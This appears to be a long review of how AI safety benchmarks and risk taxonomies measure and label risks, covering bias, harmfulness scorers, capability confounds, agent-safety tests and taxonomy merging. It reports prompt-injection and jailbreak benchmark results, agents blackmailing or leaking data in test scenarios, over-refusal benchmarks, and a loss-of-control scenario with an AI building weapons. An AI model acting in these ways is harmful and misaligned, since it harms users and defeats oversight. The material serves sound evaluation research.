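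The bias benchmarks allow a fairer test because several of them score gender and race separately. If these scores reflected gender bias and racial bias, a benchmark's gender score should correlate more with another benchmark's gender score than with its own race score. Instead, the correlation with its own race score was higher, by an average of 0.72. This suggests that different benchmarks use "gender bias" to label different things (a jingle), and that the "gender bias" and "racial bias" scores within a benchmark measure the same thing (a jangle).

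### Does BBQ measure bias or reasoning?

BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions about short descriptions of people. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to pick which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the description doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at recognizing when information is missing.

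Desai and colleagues checked this with what they call a relabeling statistic. They took BBQ's average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks and subtracted its average absolute correlation with the other bias benchmarks. For BBQ's accuracy score, the result was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A positive value means BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test than a bias test.

Companies rely on BBQ accuracy to report bias. Desai and colleagues looked at 11 commercial model releases between April 2025 and March 2026 and found that it was the only bias benchmark score reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer could raise this score by improving a model's reading comprehension, without changing how the model treats people when the text is ambiguous enough to allow a stereotype.

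The statistic doesn't prove that BBQ fails to measure bias. The other bias benchmarks correlate poorly with one another, so even a perfect measure of bias would be unlikely to correlate well with all of them. Reasoning benchmarks correlate well with one another, which makes it easier for an outside test to correlate with the whole group. As a check on their method, Desai and colleagues ran the same test on an over-refusal benchmark, which clearly kept its own label. But over-refusal benchmarks correlate with one another better than bias benchmarks do, so the check doesn't show that the method is reliable for BBQ.

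The BBQ result is more convincing because Desai and colleagues set out to test a link between the BBQ accuracy score and reasoning that an earlier analysis had already found in different data. They also found that the DecodingTrust income test correlated more with knowledge than with bias, with a statistic of 0.14. But they drew this second hypothesis from the same correlations they used to test it, so the result needs confirmation on other models.

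### Crossing five sets of prompts with five scorers

Benchmarks might disagree less if their categories had a common origin. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) chose five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI providers (*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*). Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, made up of a language-model judge and its instructions. They used every scorer on the answers to every set of prompts, making 25 combinations.

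The study covered 13 open models. Four were standard chat models, three were "abliterated" versions, whose makers had removed the tendency to refuse, and six were versions that others had trained further for fields such as finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that answer. The table shows how much the scorers differed on the prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, one of the benchmarks.

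| Scorer | What it looks for | Share of answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any degree of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer without a refusal | about 45% |
| HarmEval | An ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance that violates policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

The answers are identical in all five rows. A company could report that its models are unsafe 12% or 97% of the time and call either figure a harmfulness rate. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of comparisons between models because it rated nearly everything unsafe.

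Overall, changing the scorer moved the results more than changing the prompts. The typical spread in a model's unsafe rate (the median standard deviation) was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. But the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the difference suggestive. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that disagreement between judges varies by safety criterion and harm category, so a correction that makes two scorers agree on one category may fail on another.

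The choice of prompts and scorer mattered most for models in the middle of the ranking. Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination. One finance model moved by nine places out of 13, so a buyer comparing mid-ranked models could choose differently depending on the benchmark.

### Agreement on fraud, disagreement on privacy

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then applied the logic of the multitrait-multimethod matrix, with harm categories as the constructs and benchmarks as the methods. They calculated two averages for each category. For the first, they compared the same category in different benchmarks, for instance whether the models that help with fraud in one benchmark also help with it in another. For the second, they compared the category with others in the same benchmark, for instance fraud with malware and with adult content.

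| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | +0.029 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | +0.006 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | +0.006 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | +0.003 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | −0.026 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | −0.027 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | −0.029 |
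| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | −0.332 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | −0.387 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | −0.395 |

If a label identifies a distinct construct, the first number should be higher than the second, as it was for four of the ten categories. For privacy, a model's rank depended much more on the benchmark than on whether the questions were about privacy or another harm.

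The bottom three rows are the most likely to be jingles, where one label is used for different things. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most. Some asked how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information. One scorer may count a factual explanation as harmful, while another counts only usable instructions. Other prompts asked how a person might react if someone collected their travel history without consent, and the scorers differed on whether discussing this was unsafe at all. Many of these privacy prompts are about helping a user invade someone else's privacy, which is a different risk from a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens.

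The upper rows suggest possible jangles. Within one benchmark, the average correlation between fraud and the other categories was 0.813, so a separate fraud score adds little to the model ranking that the other scores already give. The choice of models may partly explain this. Three of the 13 had lost most of their tendency to refuse, which would put them near the unsafe end in every category and raise all the correlations. The categories might be easier to tell apart among ordinary commercial models.

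### How much can 13 models show?

A correlation from 13 models is very imprecise. The usual way to calculate its 95% interval is to convert the correlation to another scale, add and subtract a margin, and convert back:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a margin of 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.80, z is 1.10. With 13 models, the margin is 1.96 / √10 = 0.62, so the interval runs from 0.48 to 1.72 on the z scale, or from about 0.45 to 0.94 as a correlation. Rank correlations are slightly less precise. The differences in the first seven rows of the table are less than 0.03 in either direction, so we can't use them to tell whether fraud passes the test and malware fails it.

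The differences in the last three rows are more than ten times as large, but they aren't conclusive. If 0.290 and 0.685 were single correlations from two separate groups of 13 models, they would be only about 1.2 standard errors apart, and researchers normally require about two. The real figures are averages over several pairs, from the same models, so they are probably more precise than that. Khan and Hadfield-Menell publish no interval for the difference and describe the analysis as exploratory. They also matched the categories by name, so the low figure for privacy shows a problem with the shared label and not necessarily with any one benchmark. It is still a good reason to distrust comparisons of privacy scores across benchmarks.

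Correlations between safety tests can mislead when only a few models are compared. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two safety tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Across 18 models, the correlation between the tests was 0.02. The first comparison, with only seven models, had given −0.64, which suggested that models that avoided harmful tasks were worse at recognizing harmless behavior. When seven models were drawn at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

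### The same questions in two formats

Even when the label and questions stay the same, a test's results can depend on the answer format. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same items with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, the share of safe answers was 4.8 percentage points higher on BBQ and 19.6 points higher on a sycophancy benchmark. The model with the best sycophancy score also changed, from GPT-5.2 with the options to Claude Opus 4.6 without them.

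The two versions also needed different scoring. A program recorded the chosen option in one, and a language model judged the free answer in the other. The gap therefore combines the effects of format and scoring. Separating these effects hardly matters when comparing two published sycophancy scores, since published benchmarks differ in both.

Gringras also nearly committed a jingle fallacy before the main experiment. The original plan included a set of questions meant to test sycophancy. Reading them was enough to show that they asked for facts about AI systems instead, such as whether a model uses a certain component. Gringras replaced them and kept the old set as a comparison task with no safety content.

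The main experiment tested six models on four benchmarks, for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the balance between refusal and over-refusal. It produced 60,112 scored answers. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in whether an answer was safe. This mostly means that safe answers were more common on some benchmarks than on others, which can happen even if the models rank in the same order on every benchmark.

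Two smaller figures are more relevant to whether the benchmarks agree. Differences between models explained 1.5% of the variation, and the tendency of particular models to do well on particular benchmarks explained 1.9%. A model's strengths and weaknesses on individual benchmarks therefore mattered at least as much as its overall performance.

Gringras used five of the models to estimate how well a combined safety score would carry over to other benchmarks and ways of running the models. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval includes both a useless score and a good one, so the October 2026 version of the work doesn't support a conclusion as firm as that of Khan and Hadfield-Menell, who cite the work as showing almost no carry-over. The four benchmarks measure different properties, so the result applies to the umbrella label "safety"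 and not to a narrower one such as "bias".

### Safety tests for agents

The same caution applies to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), which ran 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no sign of agreement between the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). But one benchmark tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, two test whether they obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, and the fourth tests whether they break rules to reach a goal. A model may well be safe in one of these ways and unsafe in another, so most of the disagreement isn't evidence of a jingle.

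The two benchmarks on hidden instructions, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, are the only pair with the same label. Attacks against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always succeeded on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. This could mean that the two benchmarks measure different things, but InjecAgent was too easy to rank the models, since no attacks succeeded against ten of the 12. The 100% attack success rate on AgentDojo is also surprising enough that someone should check the scoring before relying on it. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare the same two benchmarks, but only five of their models had completed AgentDojo, too few to draw a conclusion.

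Wang and colleagues found a clearer problem in R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether they are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record "unsafe" catches all the unsafe ones, and 53% of its warnings are correct. Its score is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested. A model can therefore score high on a test of risk recognition by labeling records unsafe indiscriminately. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting errors on safe and unsafe records separately.

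A model can do well on one safety test and badly on another. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, the benchmark on harmful requests, but on R-Judge it correctly labeled only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model can score well because it lacks the ability to complete the task.

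Some tests that measure nearly the same behavior do agree. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a test in which users try to trick a chatbot into answering forbidden questions. Both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, but AgentHarm involves tools and the other test uses only text. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. This is the best evidence of convergent validity among the agent benchmarks, but the 95% interval is 0.17 to 0.97. Two models are missing because they couldn't complete AgentHarm, and under favorable assumptions about their scores the interval would include zero.

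## Where do psychology's tests fail for AI risks?

Psychologists developed their tests for duplicate constructs with large groups of people who answer independently. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) warns that a test can be valid for one kind of subject and useless for another. A dog would score nothing on a written intelligence test because it can't read. AI models differ from questionnaire respondents in ways that can make correlations misleading, and some AI risks aren't properties of a model.

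### General capability makes unlike tests correlate

Two tests can rank models in the same order just because larger models do better on both. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first broad study of this problem in safety benchmarks. They combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 sets of results. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with the safety benchmarks scored so that higher always meant safer.

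| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, with enough information | Answers correctly about people | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoids stereotypes when information is missing | −0.37 |
| TAP | Resists automated attempts to get around its safeguards | −0.43 |
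| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability, and that some safety research areas were a jangle for capability, meaning the same thing under a different name. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The high correlation for BBQ questions with enough information may help explain why Desai and colleagues later found that BBQ accuracy ranked models more like a reasoning test than a bias test.

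Ren and colleagues don't consider the WMDP weapons tests prone to safetywashing, because more capable models score worse on them. But a strong negative correlation with capability can mislead researchers looking for duplicates as much as a positive one. WMDP's biology and cybersecurity tests correlate with capability at −0.875 and −0.860. If they had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at about (−0.875) × (−0.860) = 0.75. A researcher who saw only that figure might conclude that knowledge of pathogens and knowledge of hacking are almost the same risk.

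The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which estimates how well two tests agree among models of equal capability:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁c × r₂c) / √((1 − r₁c²) × (1 − r₂c²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the tests, and r₁c and r₂c are their correlations with capability. If two tests correlate at 0.70 with each other and each correlates at 0.80 with capability, the partial correlation is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.17, so capability accounts for nearly all of their agreement.

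This result is sensitive to errors in the capability score. If that score has a reliability of 0.90, the tests' correlations with true capability are 0.80 / √0.90 = 0.84, and the partial correlation falls to −0.04. Adjusting for capability can also remove what the tests are supposed to measure. Knowing how to make a virus more infectious is itself a capability, so two good tests of that knowledge could have a partial correlation of 0.17 and still measure the same risk. It would be better to check whether the two tests correlate more strongly with each other than with a test of harmless biology.

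Sometimes a different score for the same property tracks accuracy less closely. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is always 100% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but its Brier score is better, at 0.10. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20. "Calibration" is therefore a jingle, one name for two different things, when one developer reports the Brier score and another reports calibration error.

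### What later studies found

The influence of capability varies with the safety test and the models. Wang and colleagues combined two knowledge tests into a capability score and compared it with other results for about 20 models. The score correlated at 0.60 with success in simulated customer-service tasks, at 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they expanded the last comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, though chance could explain the change. Researchers therefore can't apply one study's correction for capability to another study.

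In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models. They found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%, which suggests that capability doesn't explain everything. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but acknowledge that it's unclear from the data whether there are two factors or three.

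Two refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89, which is strong evidence that they measure much the same behavior. The study also classed Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench as tests of harm refusal, but Do-Not-Answer grouped with TruthfulQA, and AdvBench with a test of health questions. The study included no capability benchmarks, so its truthfulness factor could still largely reflect capability, as TruthfulQA's 0.81 correlation with capability in Ren and colleagues' data would suggest.

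### A model that includes size from the start

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposes a "structured capabilities model" that includes a model's size from the start instead of correcting for it afterwards. Ordinary factor analysis infers abilities from test scores alone, and Kearns argues that the main ability it finds is often just a stand-in for size. The proposed model has two steps:

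ability = w × ln(number of parameters) + remainder

converted score = sum of (loading × ability) + error specific to the task

The weight w measures how fast an ability grows with size, and a loading measures how much a task depends on that ability. The error term covers quirks such as an unusual answer format.

Kearns converts the scores because models improve slowly near the bottom and top of a test and faster in between. Apart from a rescaling for each task, the conversion is ln((score − g) / (1 − score)), where g is the score from guessing. With five answer options, g is 0.20, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts about three times as much as one from 0.60 to 0.65.

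Kearns fitted the new factor model to the results of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. In ordinary factor analysis, a single factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In the new factor model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets these roughly as simple counting and parsing, a feel for meaning, and keeping track of several steps. Kearns calls the single dominant factor in the ordinary analysis illusory.

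The results don't support such a strong conclusion. Converting the scores without including size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the conversion probably accounts for most of the change. Including size improved two indices that balance fit against complexity but made other measures of fit slightly worse.

Kearns also used each method to predict the top fifth of scores on a task that was not used to fit it. The average error was 1.16 for the new model and 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant, and one task accounted for about 70% of it. In a simpler analysis, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tasks have much in common besides size.

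None of the 19 tasks tests safety, so nobody yet knows whether the model would help separate AI risks. Researchers also need to know each AI model's size, which developers don't always disclose.

### Models are few and related

Many AI models are closely related to one another, unlike most people who answer a questionnaire. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen family. They could not distinguish 41 pairs of models using 40 questions from any one benchmark, and 24 of those pairs were versions or sizes of the same developer's model. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues estimated that the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in models' ranks on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% on resisting jailbreaks.

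Related models provide less information than their number suggests. For two tests that are otherwise unrelated, a rough estimate is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × a × b)

where n is the number of models, m is the number from each developer, and a and b describe how similar one developer's models are on each test, from 0 (no more than others) to 1 (identical). With 40 models, four from each of ten developers, and similarities of 0.34 and 0.57, the effective number is about 25. If each developer's models were exact copies, it would be 10.

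Testing the same models repeatedly doesn't solve this. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared general knowledge with attack success for ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, the correlation was −0.47. After removing each model's and each language's average, it was −0.03. The correlation came from average differences among the ten models and ten languages, so the 100 combinations don't count as 100 separate pieces of evidence.

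Even a large leaderboard may contain few independent models. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac reduced a set of 3,862 models to 591 by removing redundant ones. Kearns removed only models with incomplete results, so the count of 4,395 models overstates the evidence. Kearns also doubts that language models form a stable population, since companies may release only those that do well in internal tests, and new models soon replace them.

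Small samples can make individual questions look better than they are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and used one half to find the 25 questions that separated models most sharply. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their apparent power to separate models on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. A statistical method that discourages extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

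The best available remedy is to remove near-identical models, repeat the analysis without each developer in turn, and calculate uncertainty by resampling whole developers instead of single models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.02 between two agent-safety tests, but when they left out one developer at a time, it ranged from −0.22 to 0.39. These checks can prevent a false conclusion, but they can't make up for models missing from the sample.

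### Some categories are sums of parts

Most of psychology's tests assume that a construct causes the answers. Extraversion makes people enjoy parties and talk to strangers, so their answers to questions about the two should correlate. Psychologists call such a construct reflective. In a formative construct, the parts make up the whole and need not correlate. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* gives the example of measuring stress by asking about job loss, divorce and a death in the family. A person who has lost a job is not necessarily divorced, but both events add to the stress.

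The standard example is the Apgar score for newborns. Doctors and midwives rate heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin color from zero to two, then add up the ratings. A poor correlation between breathing and reflexes would not be a reason to remove breathing from the score.

Some AI risk categories are also composites. A company might define "privacy protection" as keeping training data secret and refusing to help stalkers. A model can do one well and the other badly, so a low correlation between tests of the two would not show a jingle. This difference may partly explain why Khan and Hadfield-Menell found so little agreement between privacy scores from different benchmarks.

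Researchers could misuse this argument to excuse any test whose parts disagree. *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development* discusses scales for drug withdrawal in newborns. It accepts that the syndrome causes the symptoms, which suggests a reflective construct, but favors a formative one partly because the symptoms correlate poorly. It is safer to choose the type of construct from the content of the items, as *Dutch Translation, Cultural Adaption, and Validation of the German Pelvic Floor Questionnaire* does. Its criteria are whether the construct causes the items or the reverse, whether the items are interchangeable, whether they should correlate, and whether they have the same causes and consequences. For AI risks, researchers should decide before they see the correlations.

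Two composite scores with the same name are a jingle if they have different parts or give them very different weights. Suppose model A leaks data in 10% of tests and helps stalkers in 40%, while model B leaks data in 30% and helps stalkers in 10%. If leakage counts for 80% of the privacy score, A's weighted failure rate is 16% and B's is 26%. If leakage counts for 20%, A's is 34% and B's is 14%. A buyer who wants the lower failure rate would choose A under the first weighting and B under the second, but the label "privacy" doesn't show which weighting was used.

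The remedy is to compare the lists of parts and their weights, check whether the total predicts relevant outcomes, and report each part separately. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a simple average of benchmarks gives extra weight to any behavior that several of them measure. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, gives another reason to report the parts separately. He argues that data often violate both the reflective and the formative model, because the outcomes usually have several causes rather than one.

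Psychology's methods for choosing test questions can remove the ones that detect rare failures. *Capturing patient experience* explains that developers of psychological questionnaires generally drop items that few people endorse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly removed questions on which all models behaved alike, because those questions can't help rank the models. But a safety test should keep a question about making nerve gas even if every current model refuses to answer it.

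### Risks that no benchmark can measure

Unemployment, concentration of power and competition between developers are conditions of a society or an industry. The same model can have different effects on employment depending on who uses it and what the law allows, so no score for the model can measure that risk. Benchmarks do exist for fairness, but *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a model's fairness scores reliably track who benefits or suffers in practice.

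Rare catastrophes are a different problem because there are few or no events to analyze. If the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, ten years without one would rule out only annual chances above about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Such a record can't show whether two kinds of catastrophe tend to occur together.

For these categories, researchers can compare the pathway from hazard to harm, the people affected, the evidence and the possible remedies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) provides most of the material for comparing two risks that share the label "loss of control" in this way. The entries below on affected parties are inferences from Chin's scenarios.

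| | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | One superintelligent AI system | Many AI systems with general capabilities |
| Pathway | The system carries out a plan, such as making biological weapons and drones | AI replaces human labor, and people lose their income and autonomy |
| Affected parties | Everyone, with extinction as the outcome | Displaced workers first, then people more widely |
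| Evidence | Theoretical arguments, a fictional scenario and an analogy with the 1973 coup in Chile | A scenario of an AI-dominated economy and an analogy with the 2010 Flash Crash on US stock markets |
| Remedies | Halt development before models become dangerously good at automating research, or make sure their goals are safe | Manage how society adopts AI and meet people's economic needs |

Humans lose control in both risks, but the risks otherwise differ. A developer that tests whether its model can automate AI research has addressed part of the first risk and almost none of the second. A taxonomy should therefore list them separately, or at least as separate subcategories. Unemployment is a step on the gradual pathway, so the taxonomy should link it to that category but not treat it as a duplicate.

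This comparison relies much more on judgment than a correlation does. The evidence for both pathways is thin. No AI took part in the Chilean coup, and the Flash Crash lasted less than half an hour and no one lost their autonomy. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions used to describe each risk are subjective and that each pathway is only one possible scenario. Chin also classifies the effects of gradual loss of control as "variable" in one place and "first-order" in another. Two people could fill in the table separately and compare their answers, which would at least show where the judgment is uncertain.

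Benchmarks can still help assess single steps on a pathway. A test of automated research can indicate whether one of the conditions for a sudden loss of control is present, though it can't measure the probability of that outcome.

| Type of category | Example | Usable tests | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior of a model | Refusing harmful requests | Multitrait-multimethod matrix, factor analysis, partial correlation | Remove near-copies and resample whole developers |
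| Dangerous capability | Knowledge useful for biological weapons | Correlation between tests, compared with tests of harmless knowledge in the same field | Don't treat a low partial correlation as proof of a difference |
| Composite | Privacy protection | Comparison of parts and weights, prediction of outcomes | Don't treat a low correlation between parts as proof of a jingle |
| Condition of society | Unemployment, concentration of power | Comparison of pathways, affected parties, evidence and remedies | Have at least two people judge separately |
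| Rare catastrophe | Sudden loss of control | The same comparison, plus tests of dangerous capabilities on the pathway | Don't treat a test of one step as a measure of the whole risk |

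## How can risk taxonomies be merged or linked?

Two risk taxonomies with overlapping categories can be merged into one new list or linked by recording how their categories correspond. Merging gives everyone a single vocabulary, but organizations that use one of the old lists have to convert their records. Linking avoids the conversion, but someone has to compare each pair of categories and recheck the links whenever a definition changes.

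### Best-fit framework synthesis

Slattery and colleagues built the AI Risk Repository's classification by merging. They used best-fit framework synthesis, a method from health research for combining many studies quickly. Instead of sorting all the material from scratch, a team starts with an existing taxonomy and changes it where necessary:

1. Choose the published taxonomy that best suits the purpose.
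2. Assign each collected entry to a category, using the category's definition.
3. Look for themes among the entries that don't fit, then add, redefine or rearrange categories to make room for them.
4. Repeat with the revised taxonomy until it has a place for every relevant entry.

Suppose the starting taxonomy covers misinformation and malicious use. An entry about a company that skips safety tests to release a model before a rival fits neither category. If several entries describe similar races, the team adds a category for them. The Repository's "Competitive dynamics" subdomain covers a theme that did not fit the original taxonomy.

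A drawback of starting from an existing taxonomy is that it influences the result. An entry that loosely fits an existing category will probably stay there, and only clear misfits lead to new categories. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting taxonomy acts as a "lens". To limit its effect, they classified entries by their exact wording and tried not to guess what the original authors meant. This preserves each entry's meaning but doesn't change the available categories. A second team could test this influence by repeating the synthesis from a different taxonomy.

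### Why the Repository has two schemes

Some of the collected taxonomies classified risks by cause, such as human malice or a design mistake, and others by the resulting hazard or harm, such as discrimination. The two kinds were hard to combine because specific harms often did not fit into a classification by cause, and the causes alone were too broad to identify a problem. For example, an unintended effect of an AI system after deployment could be a false medical answer or a delivery robot hitting a pedestrian. Slattery and colleagues therefore carried out the synthesis twice, once for causes and once for hazards and harms.

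The AI Risk Repository based its causal taxonomy on Yampolskiy's from 2016 because that was simple, widely cited and clearly defined. Yampolskiy's taxonomy classifies dangerous AI systems by when they became dangerous and whether the cause was a deliberate human act, a mistake, the environment or the system itself. Three rounds of revision turned this into separate questions about cause, intent and timing. The new version can distinguish harm that an AI system causes as an expected result of pursuing its goal from harm it causes unexpectedly, whereas Yampolskiy's puts both under the system itself. Each question also has an "other" option, so every entry gets exactly one answer to each.

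The Repository's domains are based on the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which has six areas of risk from language models. The most common risks that didn't fit those areas involved failures of AI systems, security attacks, and competition or weak governance. Revising the taxonomy to include them produced seven domains and 24 subdomains.

Slattery and colleagues have not tested the categories with outsiders. They acknowledge that no second person independently extracted and classified the entries, and that this would have reduced errors and bias. They report agreement of 91% and 100% on which documents to include, the first based on only 23 records, but neither figure measures how well people agree on the categories.

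### Merging from policies, standards and incidents

AIR 2024, one of the taxonomies that *AI Risk Atlas* names, takes its categories from government regulations and company policies. Each category corresponds to something that a government or company already restricts, so the taxonomy suits a compliance team but is less suited to risks that nobody has regulated yet. Categories drawn from policies can also still mean different things in practice. The five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared all drew on AI providers' usage policies, yet models' rankings on privacy questions differed greatly between benchmarks.

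Standards are harder to merge because they often describe procedures instead of risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* notes that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires organizations to assess the impact of their AI systems but does not list the risks to look for. The standard therefore has no risk categories to match, so an auditor has to take them from another source.

Standards also define "risk" differently. *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, a post by Leone de Castris on the AI Standards Hub, compares four frameworks: two ISO/IEC standards, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and a Chinese framework. In the ISO/IEC standards, risk is the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organization's objectives. The EU's AI Act and product-safety standards instead define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An addictive chatbot that makes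 money might be a success by the first definition and a serious risk by the second.

Leone de Castris combines the two views in a table that links sources of risk to what can go wrong. "Inaccurate outputs" appears under data, under the model and under the system's interaction with its surroundings. This is a sensible way to avoid false duplicates, because it treats inaccurate outputs as one problem with three sources. But the table, which Leone de Castris describes as tentative, also lists "damage to property" as a hazard, and safety engineers would call that a harm. Merging the table with a safety engineer's list of hazards would therefore create a new jingle, with "hazard" used in two different senses.

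*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) started from more than 1,500 incidents and issues in a public database called AIAAIC. More than 25 volunteers answered an open call and met at least every two weeks from June 2023. They surveyed about 50 users of the database, reviewed earlier taxonomies and human-rights charters, and asked outside experts for comments. The taxonomy has nine main categories and 69 subcategories.

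Members of the group then tested the categories by classifying real incidents separately, comparing the cases they disagreed on, and revising the definitions each week. This should make the definitions clearer, but people who have spent months discussing a category will probably agree about it more often than journalists who read its definition for the first time. The taxonomy deliberately covers only near-term, documented harms. Anyone who merges it with the Repository will therefore have categories left over, such as AI welfare, and shouldn't force them into the nearest match.

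### Linking categories without merging them

A crosswalk, which is a table that matches categories in two taxonomies, is more useful if it states how each pair is related. For example, the *AI Risk Atlas* page on "Hallucination" lists two related risks from other taxonomies under one heading. NIST's "Confabulation" means nearly the same thing as hallucination, while "Overreliance", from the security organization OWASP, means people trusting a system too much. A company that trains its staff to check answers may reduce overreliance, but its model will produce as many false statements as before.

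The *SKOS Reference*, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines five types of match. The examples below are links from AI Atlas Nexus, IBM's open-source database of AI risks.

| Match | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The categories are almost always interchangeable | IBM's "Impact on the environment" and NIST's "Environmental Impacts" |
| Close | They are interchangeable for some purposes | IBM's "Toxic output" and NIST's "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" |
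| Broad | The second category is broader | IBM's "Evasion attack" and NIST's "Information Security" |
| Narrow | The second category is narrower | NIST's "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" and IBM's "Harmful code generation" |
| Related | They are associated, but neither equivalent nor part and whole | IBM's "Toxic output" and the Repository's "Exposure to toxic content" |

The second and last rows show how much these matches depend on judgment. IBM's category covers hateful, abusive, profane and obscene output. The Repository's category includes hate speech, profanity and pornography, so it looks like at least as good a match as NIST's, which also covers instructions for self-harm and illegal activities. Yet the database lists NIST's category as a close match and the Repository's as only related.

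None of the five types is specifically for categories that partly overlap. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes a NIST method for cybersecurity and privacy documents that includes such a type. The method can record that a category equals another, is a subset or superset of it, intersects with it, or has no relationship to it. The person who makes the link also states whether it is based on the wording, the meaning or the results of applying the two concepts.

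Scarfone and colleagues recommend first writing down who will use the links and why. They also advise recording only the strongest direct relationships in most cases, because too many weak links make a table useless. They call a table that omits the type of relationship a "concept crosswalk", and consider it suitable for pointing readers to more information.

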